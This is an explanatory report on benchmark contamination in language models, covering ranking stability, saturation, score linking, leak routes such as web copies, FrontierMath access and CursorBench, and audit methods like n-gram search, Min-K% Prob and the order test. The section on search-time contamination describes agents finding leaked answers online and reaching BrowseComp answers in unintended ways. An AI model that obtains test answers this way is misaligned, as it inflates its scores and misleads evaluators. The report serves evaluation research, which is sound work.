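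Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that models' accuracy does not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that their rankings do "to a surprising degree". To test this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, an old benchmark can still show which of two models is better long after its scores have stopped being credible measures of accuracy.

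### Why rankings of language models are less stable

In most of these comparisons the competitors had trained on the same images, so a higher rank reflected a better design or training method. But developers of language models each choose their own training data and usually keep it secret. Hardt points out that a weaker model may then rank higher because it trained more on the test task, a problem described earlier. He also warns that adding a few weak models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can change the order of the best ones.

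*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured how closely 24 benchmarks agree in ranking 61 open models. It used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52, so if there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. Random orderings would agree on 50%.

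They then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from unequal preparation rather than differences in ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks with a method that needs no training data, so the adjustment is also possible for benchmarks that have only a test set.

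None of the 61 models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. They weaken the argument for relying on an old benchmark's ranking, which may partly reflect which developers prepared for it. But they also weaken the argument for trusting the ranking from a single unfamiliar dataset, because some models can be better prepared for its format than others.

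### Saturation in public and private tests

An evaluator may accept these losses in the hope that a private test will stay useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues looked for evidence of this among their 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its apparent maximum and it can no longer reliably separate them.

To measure this, they took the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅, as fractions, and calculated

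S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²), where SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n).

Here *n* is the number of test items and SE is an estimate of how far apart two scores might be by chance. The index *S* is 1 when the five best models tie, and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The team counted a value of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The second formula has √*n* where the usual margin of error would have *n*, because the team wanted to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench page, the best score is 90.52% and the fifth-best is 88.65%. If Vals AI used all 1,055 problems of version 6, the index is 0.94, which counts as very high saturation. With *n* in place of √*n*, it would be 0.14, which counts as low. The same change moved most of the 60 benchmarks into a different category but largely preserved their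 order. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Public and private benchmarks had similar values, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private tests were half as likely to be saturated as public ones, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four were saturated, and the private rate would then look no different from the public one. The study also compared benchmarks at a single point in time, so it can't show how quickly either kind stopped separating models.

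Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because adding items lowers the index even when the gap between the models stays the same. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had high saturation, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this difference could be due to chance.

Saturation and contamination are different problems. Models can reach the top of a test they have never seen by becoming good at the task, so private tests will saturate as surely as public ones. A contaminated benchmark may still separate models clearly but rank them in the wrong order. The study's finding about private tests is therefore not a reason to stop keeping items secret to prevent exposure. It means that secret tests, like public ones, will eventually need harder questions, and each replacement brings the same loss of baselines.

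In a summary of the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) note that regulators need stable measuring tools, but that governments often can't update an official list of benchmarks as quickly as the benchmarks become outdated.

### Linking scores from two tests

An evaluator can recover some comparability through score linking, which places scores from two tests on one scale. A common starting point is the logistic formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many large exams:

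P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When θ equals *b*, the model has an even chance. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P), turns the formula into a subtraction:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b.

If all items in a test are about equally difficult, the same equation describes the whole score. Moving to a harder test then lowers every model's log-odds by the same amount.

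Suppose that several models with no exposure to either test score 80% on the old one and 60% on the new one. Their log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, so the new test is harder by 0.98 units. Subtracting 0.98 from the log-odds of any other old score predicts the new one:

| Old test | Predicted on the new test | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points |
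| 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 95% | 88% | 7 points |

A model scores 80% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The new test's difficulty accounts for 20 points of the 30-point drop, so the model scores 10 points below the predicted 60%. The estimated inflation of its old score is about 7 points rather than 10, because adding 0.98 to the log-odds of its new score, to correct for the difference in difficulty, gives an old score of about 73%.

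The CIFAR-10 results suggest that log-odds are a better scale than percentage points for this purpose. The best model's accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker model's fell by 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. In log-odds, the drops were much closer, at 1.06 and 0.78.

The method assumes that the reference models were not exposed to either test. Models that are certain to be unexposed are often old and weak, which was a problem for the GSM1k comparison. The method also assumes that both tests call on the same ability to the same extent. If the new test requires long answers and the suspected model is bad at those, the model will fall short even if it was never exposed to the old test. Practice on the old test's format also produces a shortfall, which linking can't distinguish from a leak. Chance affects all the scores, so a 10-point shortfall on a few dozen items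 would be weak evidence of a leak.

Real tests mix easy and hard items. Recht and colleagues describe a similar model, based on the bell curve instead of the logistic formula, in which difficulty varies from item to item. Once the scores are converted to that scale, old and new scores lie on a straight line with slope

√(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1),

where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely difficulty varies in the old and new tests. A single shift is correct only when the two are equal and the slope is 1. Reference models with a range of abilities would let an evaluator estimate the slope as well as the shift. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration of how such straight lines could arise, not as the true explanation. In the worked example the slope makes no difference, because the suspected model has the same old score as the reference models. The further apart those scores are, the more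 the prediction depends on the formula.

Versions of a test are easier to link when the test changes gradually. Consecutive versions of LiveBench share about five sixths of their questions, so an evaluator can use models' results on the shared questions to estimate how much harder the new ones are. However, errors in these estimates add up over many updates, and the shared questions have had longer than the new ones to enter models' training data.

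### Reporting both tests

Scores on an old benchmark can be linked to scores on a new one only if some models have been run on both, so an evaluator who plans to drop a benchmark should first run the same models on the old and new tests. Running the old test adds little work because its items and scorer already exist. Its scores can be compared with those of earlier models, and the new test's scores show how the models perform on less familiar material.

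Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Some models did well on both, but others, mostly fine-tuned open models, did well on HumanEval and much worse on LiveCodeBench. The team suspected that these models were overfitted to HumanEval. Without the HumanEval scores, the team would have seen that the models were weak at LiveCodeBench's problems, but not that they were weaker than their published results suggested. LiveCodeBench's greater difficulty may account for some of the gap.

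Developers can also publish what they know about the model's exposure to each benchmark alongside its score, as Anthropic did for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Readers then know that both tests were at least partly familiar to the model, so a small gap between the two scores would be weak evidence against inflation.

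## How unfamiliar datasets leak, and how leaks are slowed

Whether a dataset is unfamiliar depends on the model and the date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives May 2025 as the cutoff for the model's public web training data, so questions published in January 2026 would be new to it if the public web were its only source. The same questions may be in the training data of Anthropic's next model. An evaluator who reuses a dataset therefore has to find out where the items have been since the last test, and justify calling the dataset unfamiliar again for each new model.

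### Copies on the web

Once a dataset is public, other sites copy it, and developers' quality filters can then favour the copies. Many developers rank web pages with a classifier and keep only the top-ranked ones. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web collection and ranked everything with four classifiers. The classifiers that make training most efficient also tended to rank the benchmark documents highest. If a developer keeps the top 5% of pages and a leaked item is always among them, the item's share of the text becomes 20 times larger (1/0.05). *Gaperon* reports roughly this increase for one widely used classifier, while the team's own classifier did not noticeably favour test items.

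Filtering alone raises the share of test items in the training text but not the number of copies. But developers often repeat the text they rate highest. Droste and colleagues report, for example, that the Soofi S team trained on its best web text two to six times.

### Questions sent to a commercial model

An evaluator who tests a commercial model through its interface gives the developer the questions. The developer also receives reference answers if the evaluator includes worked examples or asks the model to grade responses. The terms of the account determine whether any of this reaches a later model's training data. Claude Opus 4.6's training data included conversations from users who had agreed to have them used for training. Those conversations could be more recent than May 2025, because Anthropic gives that date only for public web text.

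Evaluators can choose an account whose terms bar the developer from training on submitted data, and keep a copy of those terms. It is still safer to treat the items as possibly exposed to that developer's later models. RepLiQA took this approach after sending the first part of its dataset to outside companies.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

Test items can also leak through training sets built from benchmarks, as happened when reworded GPQA questions got into Soofi S's training data. The whole set of reworded benchmark questions made up only about 0.05% of the data pool for the second training phase.

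After readers found the questions in July 2026, the team removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison and released a corrected dataset. The ranking did not change, but the withdrawn results included one that had been prominent at launch. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had reported that the new data recipe raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 9.6 points over a model with the same architecture.

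Members of the project argue that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. They also cite an evaluation by the company Ellamind, which used test data it had withheld and confirmed the results. That evidence is useful, but the check was not independent, because Ellamind belongs to the consortium and some of its staff are on the model's core team.

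The team now checks each benchmark's splits against the original publication, which would have kept GPQA out. It also now searches the training data for runs of words that occur in its tests. The search of Olmo 3's data described earlier suggests that such a search would have missed most of the reworded GPQA items.

### CursorBench and a developer's own code

A private dataset can leak inside the company that owns it. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents and tests models on CursorBench, whose tasks come from real sessions in the editor. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record the questions they ask a model and use the code changes they later submit as the answers. The company takes the tasks from internal code to reduce the risk of exposure and refreshes them every two to three months.

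In July 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage on CursorBench, though the exact effect is unclear. Cursor left the benchmark out of the announcement, removed the snapshot from the training data for future models and began work on a larger update of the test. However, the caption of the results chart on the product page, *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, lists CursorBench, so a reader could see the score without seeing the footnote.

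How much the snapshot helped probably depends on when Cursor took it. If engineers had already added their solution to a task, the model may have trained on the answer. Otherwise, it could still have learned the project's names and structure, and the experiment with disguised codebases suggests that this familiarity helps. Refreshing the tasks removes the old answers, but if the new tasks come from the same codebase, it doesn't reduce the model's familiarity with that codebase.

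### Answers that agents find during the test

An agent with web access can look up an answer that was never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. This problem is separate from exposure in training, as is the problem of solutions left in SWE-bench Pro's repositories.

The team ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches the web and reads pages before answering, on six sets of medical questions. They recorded every page the agent opened, and a language model judged whether the page gave away the answer. When people checked these judgements on one of the benchmarks, they found that the model had caught 83% of the leaks and had not flagged any page wrongly. The counts below are sums of the team's categories.

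| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (8%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 3 (2%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

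Most of the gain from searching was legitimate. On MedXpertQA, accuracy rose 12 points even though the agent found leaked answers to only 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and 85% of the others. If both groups are equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 points to the score. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption and put the largest inflation they found at 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

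Leaks also depend on the agent, so an evaluator who finds few with one agent can't assume there will be few with another. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for 3% of questions on the full test.

Cutting off the web would prevent these leaks, but some benchmarks are meant to test web searching. OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require an agent to find obscure facts online. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on it after an improved detection method found answers the model had reached in unintended ways. In the best single-agent run, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a run where one agent delegated work to others, it found 11 such answers, blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions.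 The agents got eight of the 11 right without the leaks, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Rerunning the 11 questions lowered the score by 0.24 points, whereas marking them all wrong would have lowered it by 0.87. Rerunning is fairer, because an agent that found a leaked answer might have solved the problem anyway. The corrections are tiny, but Anthropic's original method had missed these cases, and the improved one may have missed others.

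For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks a list of websites, has another model read every transcript for signs of a leaked answer, and has people review the suspicious ones. A blocklist covers only sites that someone has thought of, so reviewing the transcripts is the more important safeguard.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that the makers of a dataset put in its files. Model developers can search their training data for the string and discard any file that contains it. Evaluators can also test whether a model reproduces the string, which would suggest that the model trained on a file containing it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with a canary string in every task.

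The filter works only if developers use it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it offers no protection against a developer who wants the test in the training data. It also fails by accident whenever someone copies or rewords the questions and leaves out the string.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, describes a detection procedure for its 28-character string. Software first looks for an exact match in the model's output, ignoring case and extra spaces. It then compares the string with every stretch of output of the same length and calculates

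similarity = 1 − d/28,

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. One wrong character gives 0.96. However, 22 of the 28 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". A model that guessed this pattern and got the other six characters wrong would still reach 0.79, so the threshold for a match has to be well above that.

The same string marks both the public repository and the unpublished items. The paper argues that if a model reproduces the string, and the model's developers never had access to the repository, the private items must have leaked. That inference is weak because the string is also printed in the paper. Different strings for the public and private items would show which had leaked.

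### Locked files

Encrypting a file or putting it behind a login keeps out crawlers that collect only openly readable text. A login should keep out Anthropic's crawler, which the company says does not access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. But a login does not stop an authorised user from posting the questions elsewhere, and Al-Lawati and colleagues note that restricted benchmarks can still reach training data through collections assembled from other sources.

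Encryption has a similar limit, since anyone who runs the test must be able to decrypt the file. If the password is published next to the file, an ordinary crawler will store only scrambled text, but a person can decrypt it in seconds, and an agent that can run code might be able to as well.

### Datasets for testing but not for training

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but cannot learn from. Developers train a model on a text by reducing its loss, which they can't calculate without the text's tokens. Once a model has processed a question, though, it can answer without the question's tokens, because each layer has stored numbers called keys and values for every token, and the model uses these to write its answer.

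A benchmark's makers would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model. They would then publish the stored keys and values, the state of the question's last token in the model's second-to-last layer, and the correct answer in plain text. To test a different model, an evaluator would convert these numbers into that model's internal format, using a translation that needs to be worked out only once for each pair of models. The files would be large but manageable. The poster for Al-Lawati and colleagues' paper gives an estimate of about 3.7 gigabytes for MMLU after discarding 88% of the stored entries.

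The proposal requires that recovering the question is impractical, that the model answers much as it would from the text, and that the translation works for any model. The first two requirements conflict, because if the numbers hold enough information for a model to answer the question, someone could ask the model to repeat it. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss attacks that recover text from stored keys and values, and suggest adding noise or keeping the anchor model's weights secret. But noise that hides the question may also make it harder to answer.

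A determined developer could also hold the published numbers fixed and train the model to produce the published answers. That isn't a standard training method, so the scheme would protect better against accidents than against cheating. Translation errors are another problem, because they might lower a model's score just because it differs greatly from the anchor. The scheme also needs adapting for tasks in which an agent takes many steps, so it can't yet be used with tests like SWE-bench.

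### The dispute over private test sets

Test owners can also keep the items private instead of publishing them in a protected file. On the page for a discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, supporters of this approach argue that public tests routinely end up in training data, and that developers optimise for well-known benchmarks and report the results that suit them. They say contamination becomes impossible by design if the owner never releases the test, runs it under controlled conditions and keeps renewing it, because models cannot train on it.

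Private data can still enter training, as the code behind CursorBench's tasks did. Secrecy removes the most common route, collection from the web. To prevent leaks by other routes, the owner must keep the items away from anyone who trains models and must be able to run commercial models without their developers keeping the questions.

Critics also point out that developers can use the scores from a private test to guide their work. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a private test of 300 questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best of the 20 will score about 55% on average. If the developer reports that score, it will be about 5 points too high, even though no question has leaked. The test's owner can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or by testing the chosen version again on new questions.

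### Who had access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became the best-known case in this dispute. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while other models had scored less than 2%. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A contractor for Epoch AI complained publicly about this in January 2025.

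Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that was not yet finished. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, although the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors.

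Replying to the original complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's associate director Tamay Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training. Outsiders cannot inspect a verbal agreement. Even if OpenAI kept to it, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide which kinds of mathematics to train its models on. This does not show that OpenAI did so, but its competitors did not have the same opportunity.

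The holdout set was meant to settle such doubts, and Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI. But according to Epoch AI's clarification, OpenAI would receive the problem statements, though not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messages about the set muddled, partly because one Epoch AI official had suggested that it already existed. Withholding the solutions is a real safeguard for problems this hard, but a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them.

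A reserve of 50 problems is also small. If a model solves 25% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so only a large gap between its scores on the reserve and on the other problems would be noticeable. Each use gives the developer more information about the reserve, so an owner should save it for occasional checks.

By July 2025 FrontierMath had 350 problems, including 50 in a harder fourth tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 12 of the 350 as public. Readers can use those 12 to judge the style of the test, but not to find errors in the other 338.

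### Release dates and replacement

Outsiders cannot check private items, but an owner can partly address this by promising to publish them on a set date. Outsiders can then check the questions and old scores, though only after people have relied on them. Once published, the items are no longer useful for testing later models, so the owner needs replacements ready. RepLiQA and GSM1k both came with such promises.

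Regularly replacing benchmark tasks limits how long any one leak matters, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, uses three-part version numbers to show whether old results can be reused. When the first number changes, for instance because the tasks have changed, evaluators must run their models again. When the second changes, they only need to regrade the old attempts, and when the third changes, the old scores still hold. Version 4.0 removed tasks that models had largely mastered, so scores from version 3 can't be carried over.

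## Audits that look for exposure

A contamination audit looks for evidence of exposure in either the training data or the model's behaviour. Developers can search the data, but most outsiders can only query the model and infer what it trained on from its answers or output probabilities.

### Searching for shared runs of words

Most searches of training data look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Suppose a test item contains the sentence "A train leaves Paris at noon and reaches Lyon at two", and a page in the training data has "The train leaves Paris at noon and approaches Lyon at two". With *n* = 3, five of the test sentence's nine runs also occur on the page: "train leaves Paris", "leaves Paris at", "Paris at noon", "at noon and" and "Lyon at two". With *n* = 8, the search finds no match because the longest run the two sentences share is six words.

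A developer also needs a rule for when an item counts as contaminated. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, collected the rules behind several well-known models:

| Model | What the search looks for | When an item counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark | At least one run matches |
| PaLM (2022) | Runs of 8 | At least 70% of the item's runs match |
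| Llama 2 (2023) | Runs of 10 or more tokens, with up to four mismatches | Matching runs cover a set share of the item's tokens, such as 20% or 80% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Three random strings of 50 characters from the item | At least one string matches |

With runs of three words, GPT-3's rule would flag the train sentence. PaLM's rule would not, because only 56% of the runs match. Llama 2's rule would flag it even at the 80% threshold, because the matching runs cover at least 9 of the 11 words.

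Li (2023) reports in *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Llama Series Models* that GPT-3's rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests. Such a high count can be misleading, because the search may have matched only a test's source passages, as happened with ANLI.

### What developers report

Li criticised developers' own audits as incomplete. OpenAI's audit of GPT-4 covered the pretraining data but left out later fine-tuning, and Meta reported contamination figures for only 2 of the more than 20 benchmarks it used for Llama 2. Outsiders could seldom run the missing checks themselves because they did not have the training data. When Fu, Uzuner and colleagues checked the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 for *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2025), none had disclosed its training data.

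Google measured the effect of leaked test material on its Gemini models by fine-tuning on it. According to Singh and colleagues, training on web pages with extracts from HellaSwag raised one model's score on that test by 4.9 points and another's by 8.2. Training Gemini 1.5 on reformatted HumanEval problems raised its score by 14.6 points. These experiments show how much a leak could raise a score, but they don't show whether a leak happened.

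More recent disclosures include checks on the model's behaviour as well as its data. Anthropic, for example, checked Claude Opus 4.7 for memorisation and reviewed transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6, as described earlier. Searches by meaning are still rare, even though searches for exact wording miss most semantic duplicates.

Outsiders can sometimes search a substitute for the training data. Li estimated that web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, collected between 2017 and 2020, made up about 82% of the training data for the first Llama models. The archive was too large to search in full, so Li looked up each test question and its correct answer on Bing, then checked whether the archive's index listed the matching page. The index listed matching pages for 1,213 of 11,322 MMLU questions.

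Bing found 712 of 1,335 questions from C-Eval, a Chinese test, but only 3 were on pages in the relevant part of the archive. A copy on the web is therefore weak evidence that a particular model was trained on the question. Meta also filtered the archive before training, so even an archived page may not have been in the training data.

### ConTAM: judging a search by its effect on scores

Different overlap rules flag different items, and there is usually no list of true leaks to check them against. Singh and colleagues instead judged each rule by whether models do better on the items it flags. They call their method ConTAM, short for Contamination Threshold Analysis Method. Its main quantity is the estimated performance gain:

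gain = score on all items − score on the unflagged items.

Suppose a search flags 400 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and a model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the other 600. Its overall score is 68%, which is 8 points higher than its score on the unflagged items, so the estimated gain is 8 points. To allow for chance, ConTAM divides the gain by σ/√N, where *N* is the number of unflagged items and σ is the standard deviation of the results on the whole benchmark. The result here is 0.08/(0.466/√600) = 4.2, far more than chance would normally produce.

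The team compared four overlap measures on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models whose training data they could search. Three measures came from the reports on GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2. The new one, longest match, is the length of the longest shared run divided by the length of the item, which would be 6 of 11 words in the train sentence. This avoids adding up unrelated fragments from different pages, such as the stock phrases common in mathematics problems.

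The longest-match measure detected a gain beyond chance in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, while the other measures detected one in 33 to 37. It was the only measure to detect any gain on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP. Runs of 8 tokens worked better than runs of 10, 13 or 20. Ignoring runs that appeared only once in the training data made the search miss items that seemed to have helped the model.

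Contamination raised the largest Llama model's score by an estimated 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On two common-sense tests, some searches flagged up to about half the items, but no model did noticeably better on those items. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their searches missed relevant items or flagged too many irrelevant ones.

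The estimated gain is only a correlation, though. Items with common wording may be easier, so a model would score higher on them even without exposure. The team also chose the threshold separately for each model and benchmark to make the result as clear as possible, which tends to make the gain look larger. Testing a comparable model that had not seen the flagged text on the same items would show how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

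A single match can be hard to interpret. One GSM8K problem involves 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest training text had "84 cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. The team thinks the larger models probably benefited from a similar problem, but those models may just have been better at arithmetic.

### Min-K% Prob

Without the training data, an auditor can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's output probabilities whether a text was in its training data. A widely used method is Min-K% Prob, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). Its input is a text and the probability the model gives each token. It keeps only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

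Min-K% = (1/m) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the *m* tokens kept. The assumption is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from its training data contains fewer.

An auditor can score a ten-token text by averaging the natural logs of the probabilities the model gives to the least likely 20% of its tokens, which is two tokens. If those probabilities are 2% and 5%, the score is −3.45. If the model has seen the text and gives the two tokens 30% and 40%, the score is −1.06. The auditor treats a text as seen if its score is above some threshold.

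Researchers usually measure such methods by the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The paper that introduced Min-K% Prob reports that the method's AUC was 7.4% higher than the best earlier method's on WikiMIA, a test set of Wikipedia pages about events. The seen pages in WikiMIA are older than the models, and the unseen ones are newer.

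### When a date looks like membership

A page about a recent event contains names and phrases to which an older model assigns low probability, so Min-K% Prob can separate old pages from new ones without detecting exposure. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested this with Wikipedia text from the Pile, a public training collection. The seen texts came from the Pile's training part and the unseen texts from its validation part, so the two groups did not differ systematically in date or subject. Min-K% Prob's AUC was close to 50%, compared with nearly 70% on WikiMIA.

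*SoK* (2024) found the same weakness in all six datasets it examined, each of which had been used to test membership inference. It applied a classifier based on word counts, without using a language model, and found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts in every dataset. A method can therefore score well on such a dataset by recognising when a text was written or what it is about.

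Fu and colleagues compared texts from the same source, usually taking 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen ones at random. They tried 12 statistics, including three versions of Min-K% Prob. The table gives the average AUC, with the lowest and highest results where they tested several kinds of text:

| Model | Training stage | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Pretraining | 49.0% to 51.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Pretraining | 49.0% to 53.3% |
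| Zephyr 7B | Fine-tuning | 55.9% |
| BioMistral-NLU 7B | Fine-tuning | 52.0% to 74.1% |

The methods were barely better than guessing on pretraining text. Fine-tuning text was sometimes much easier to detect, and on one medical dataset the best statistic reached 99.4%. The AUC rose when the team took the seen texts from a subject that was easy for the model to predict and the unseen texts from a harder one, and it fell when they did the reverse. The method was therefore mainly measuring how predictable the subject was.

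*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the poor results on pretraining text. A model trained on a huge dataset, mostly in a single pass, may retain little trace of any one text. Seen and unseen texts also share so many phrases that the distinction between them is unclear. Benchmark items can be easier to detect than ordinary text if the training data contains many copies of them, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues.

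Newer work has not solved this problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses an updated WikiMIA with a later dividing date, but acknowledges that this version probably has the same flaw. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob averaged only 56% to 62% over five models, and 53% to 58% on paraphrased texts.

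*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) shows that stronger attacks can succeed on pretrained models, but they require training reference models for comparison, which costs far more than most evaluators can spend on an audit.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of a benchmark's items, so it doesn't need comparable unseen texts. A model that trained on the published file may assign a higher probability to the items in their published order than in any other. The base model that reproduced HumanEval problems in their original order provided informal evidence of the same kind.

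The test's input is the whole dataset in its published order, along with access to the model's output probabilities. The auditor shuffles the items *m* times and counts how many shuffled versions the model finds more probable than the published one. If that number is *b*, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001. When the published order is arbitrary and the model has not seen the file, a result this extreme will occur about once in 1,000 tests. The test therefore has a known false-alarm rate, unlike Min-K% Prob.

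Getting much smaller p-values this way would take an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the dataset into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they calculate

s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders,

and use a standard statistical test (a t-test) to check whether the average of *s* is above zero.

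They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after inserting ten small test sets into its training data. The test did not detect the three sets inserted once, which had p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For every set inserted at least ten times, the p-value was below one in a billion. In a further experiment, the test detected some sets at two copies, but the practical lower limit for detection was around four.

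The team then audited Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two older models on eight public benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With 31 tests, there is about a 3% chance of at least one result that low even if no model had seen any benchmark, so the team did not treat the result as proof that Mistral had seen ARC-Easy.

The test's guarantee against false alarms holds only if the examples are in arbitrary order. If items are numbered or near-duplicates are listed together, a model can assign the published order a higher probability than other orders even if it never trained on the file. When the team ran the test on models that could not have trained on the benchmarks, it flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, so the team excluded them.

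*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to several models with about 7 billion parameters and, using a threshold of 0.001, reported contamination with four multilingual datasets. One was XQuAD, whose file groups questions about the same passage together. Shuffling breaks up these groups, so even a model that had never seen the dataset could assign a higher probability to the published order. Testing a model that predates the datasets would help show whether they leaked into training data.

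The test can also miss a leak. If a developer mixes benchmark items individually into other data, the training data does not preserve their published order.

### The Data Contamination Quiz

An auditor who can see only a model's written answers can ask it to recite a test item, as OpenAI did in its probe of SWE-bench Verified. But a model may recognise text that it can't or won't recite. *Data Contamination Quiz*, by Golchin and Surdeanu, therefore uses multiple-choice questions. One option is the exact text of a test item, three are versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and the last is "none of these". They assume that a model trained on the exact text will pick the original.

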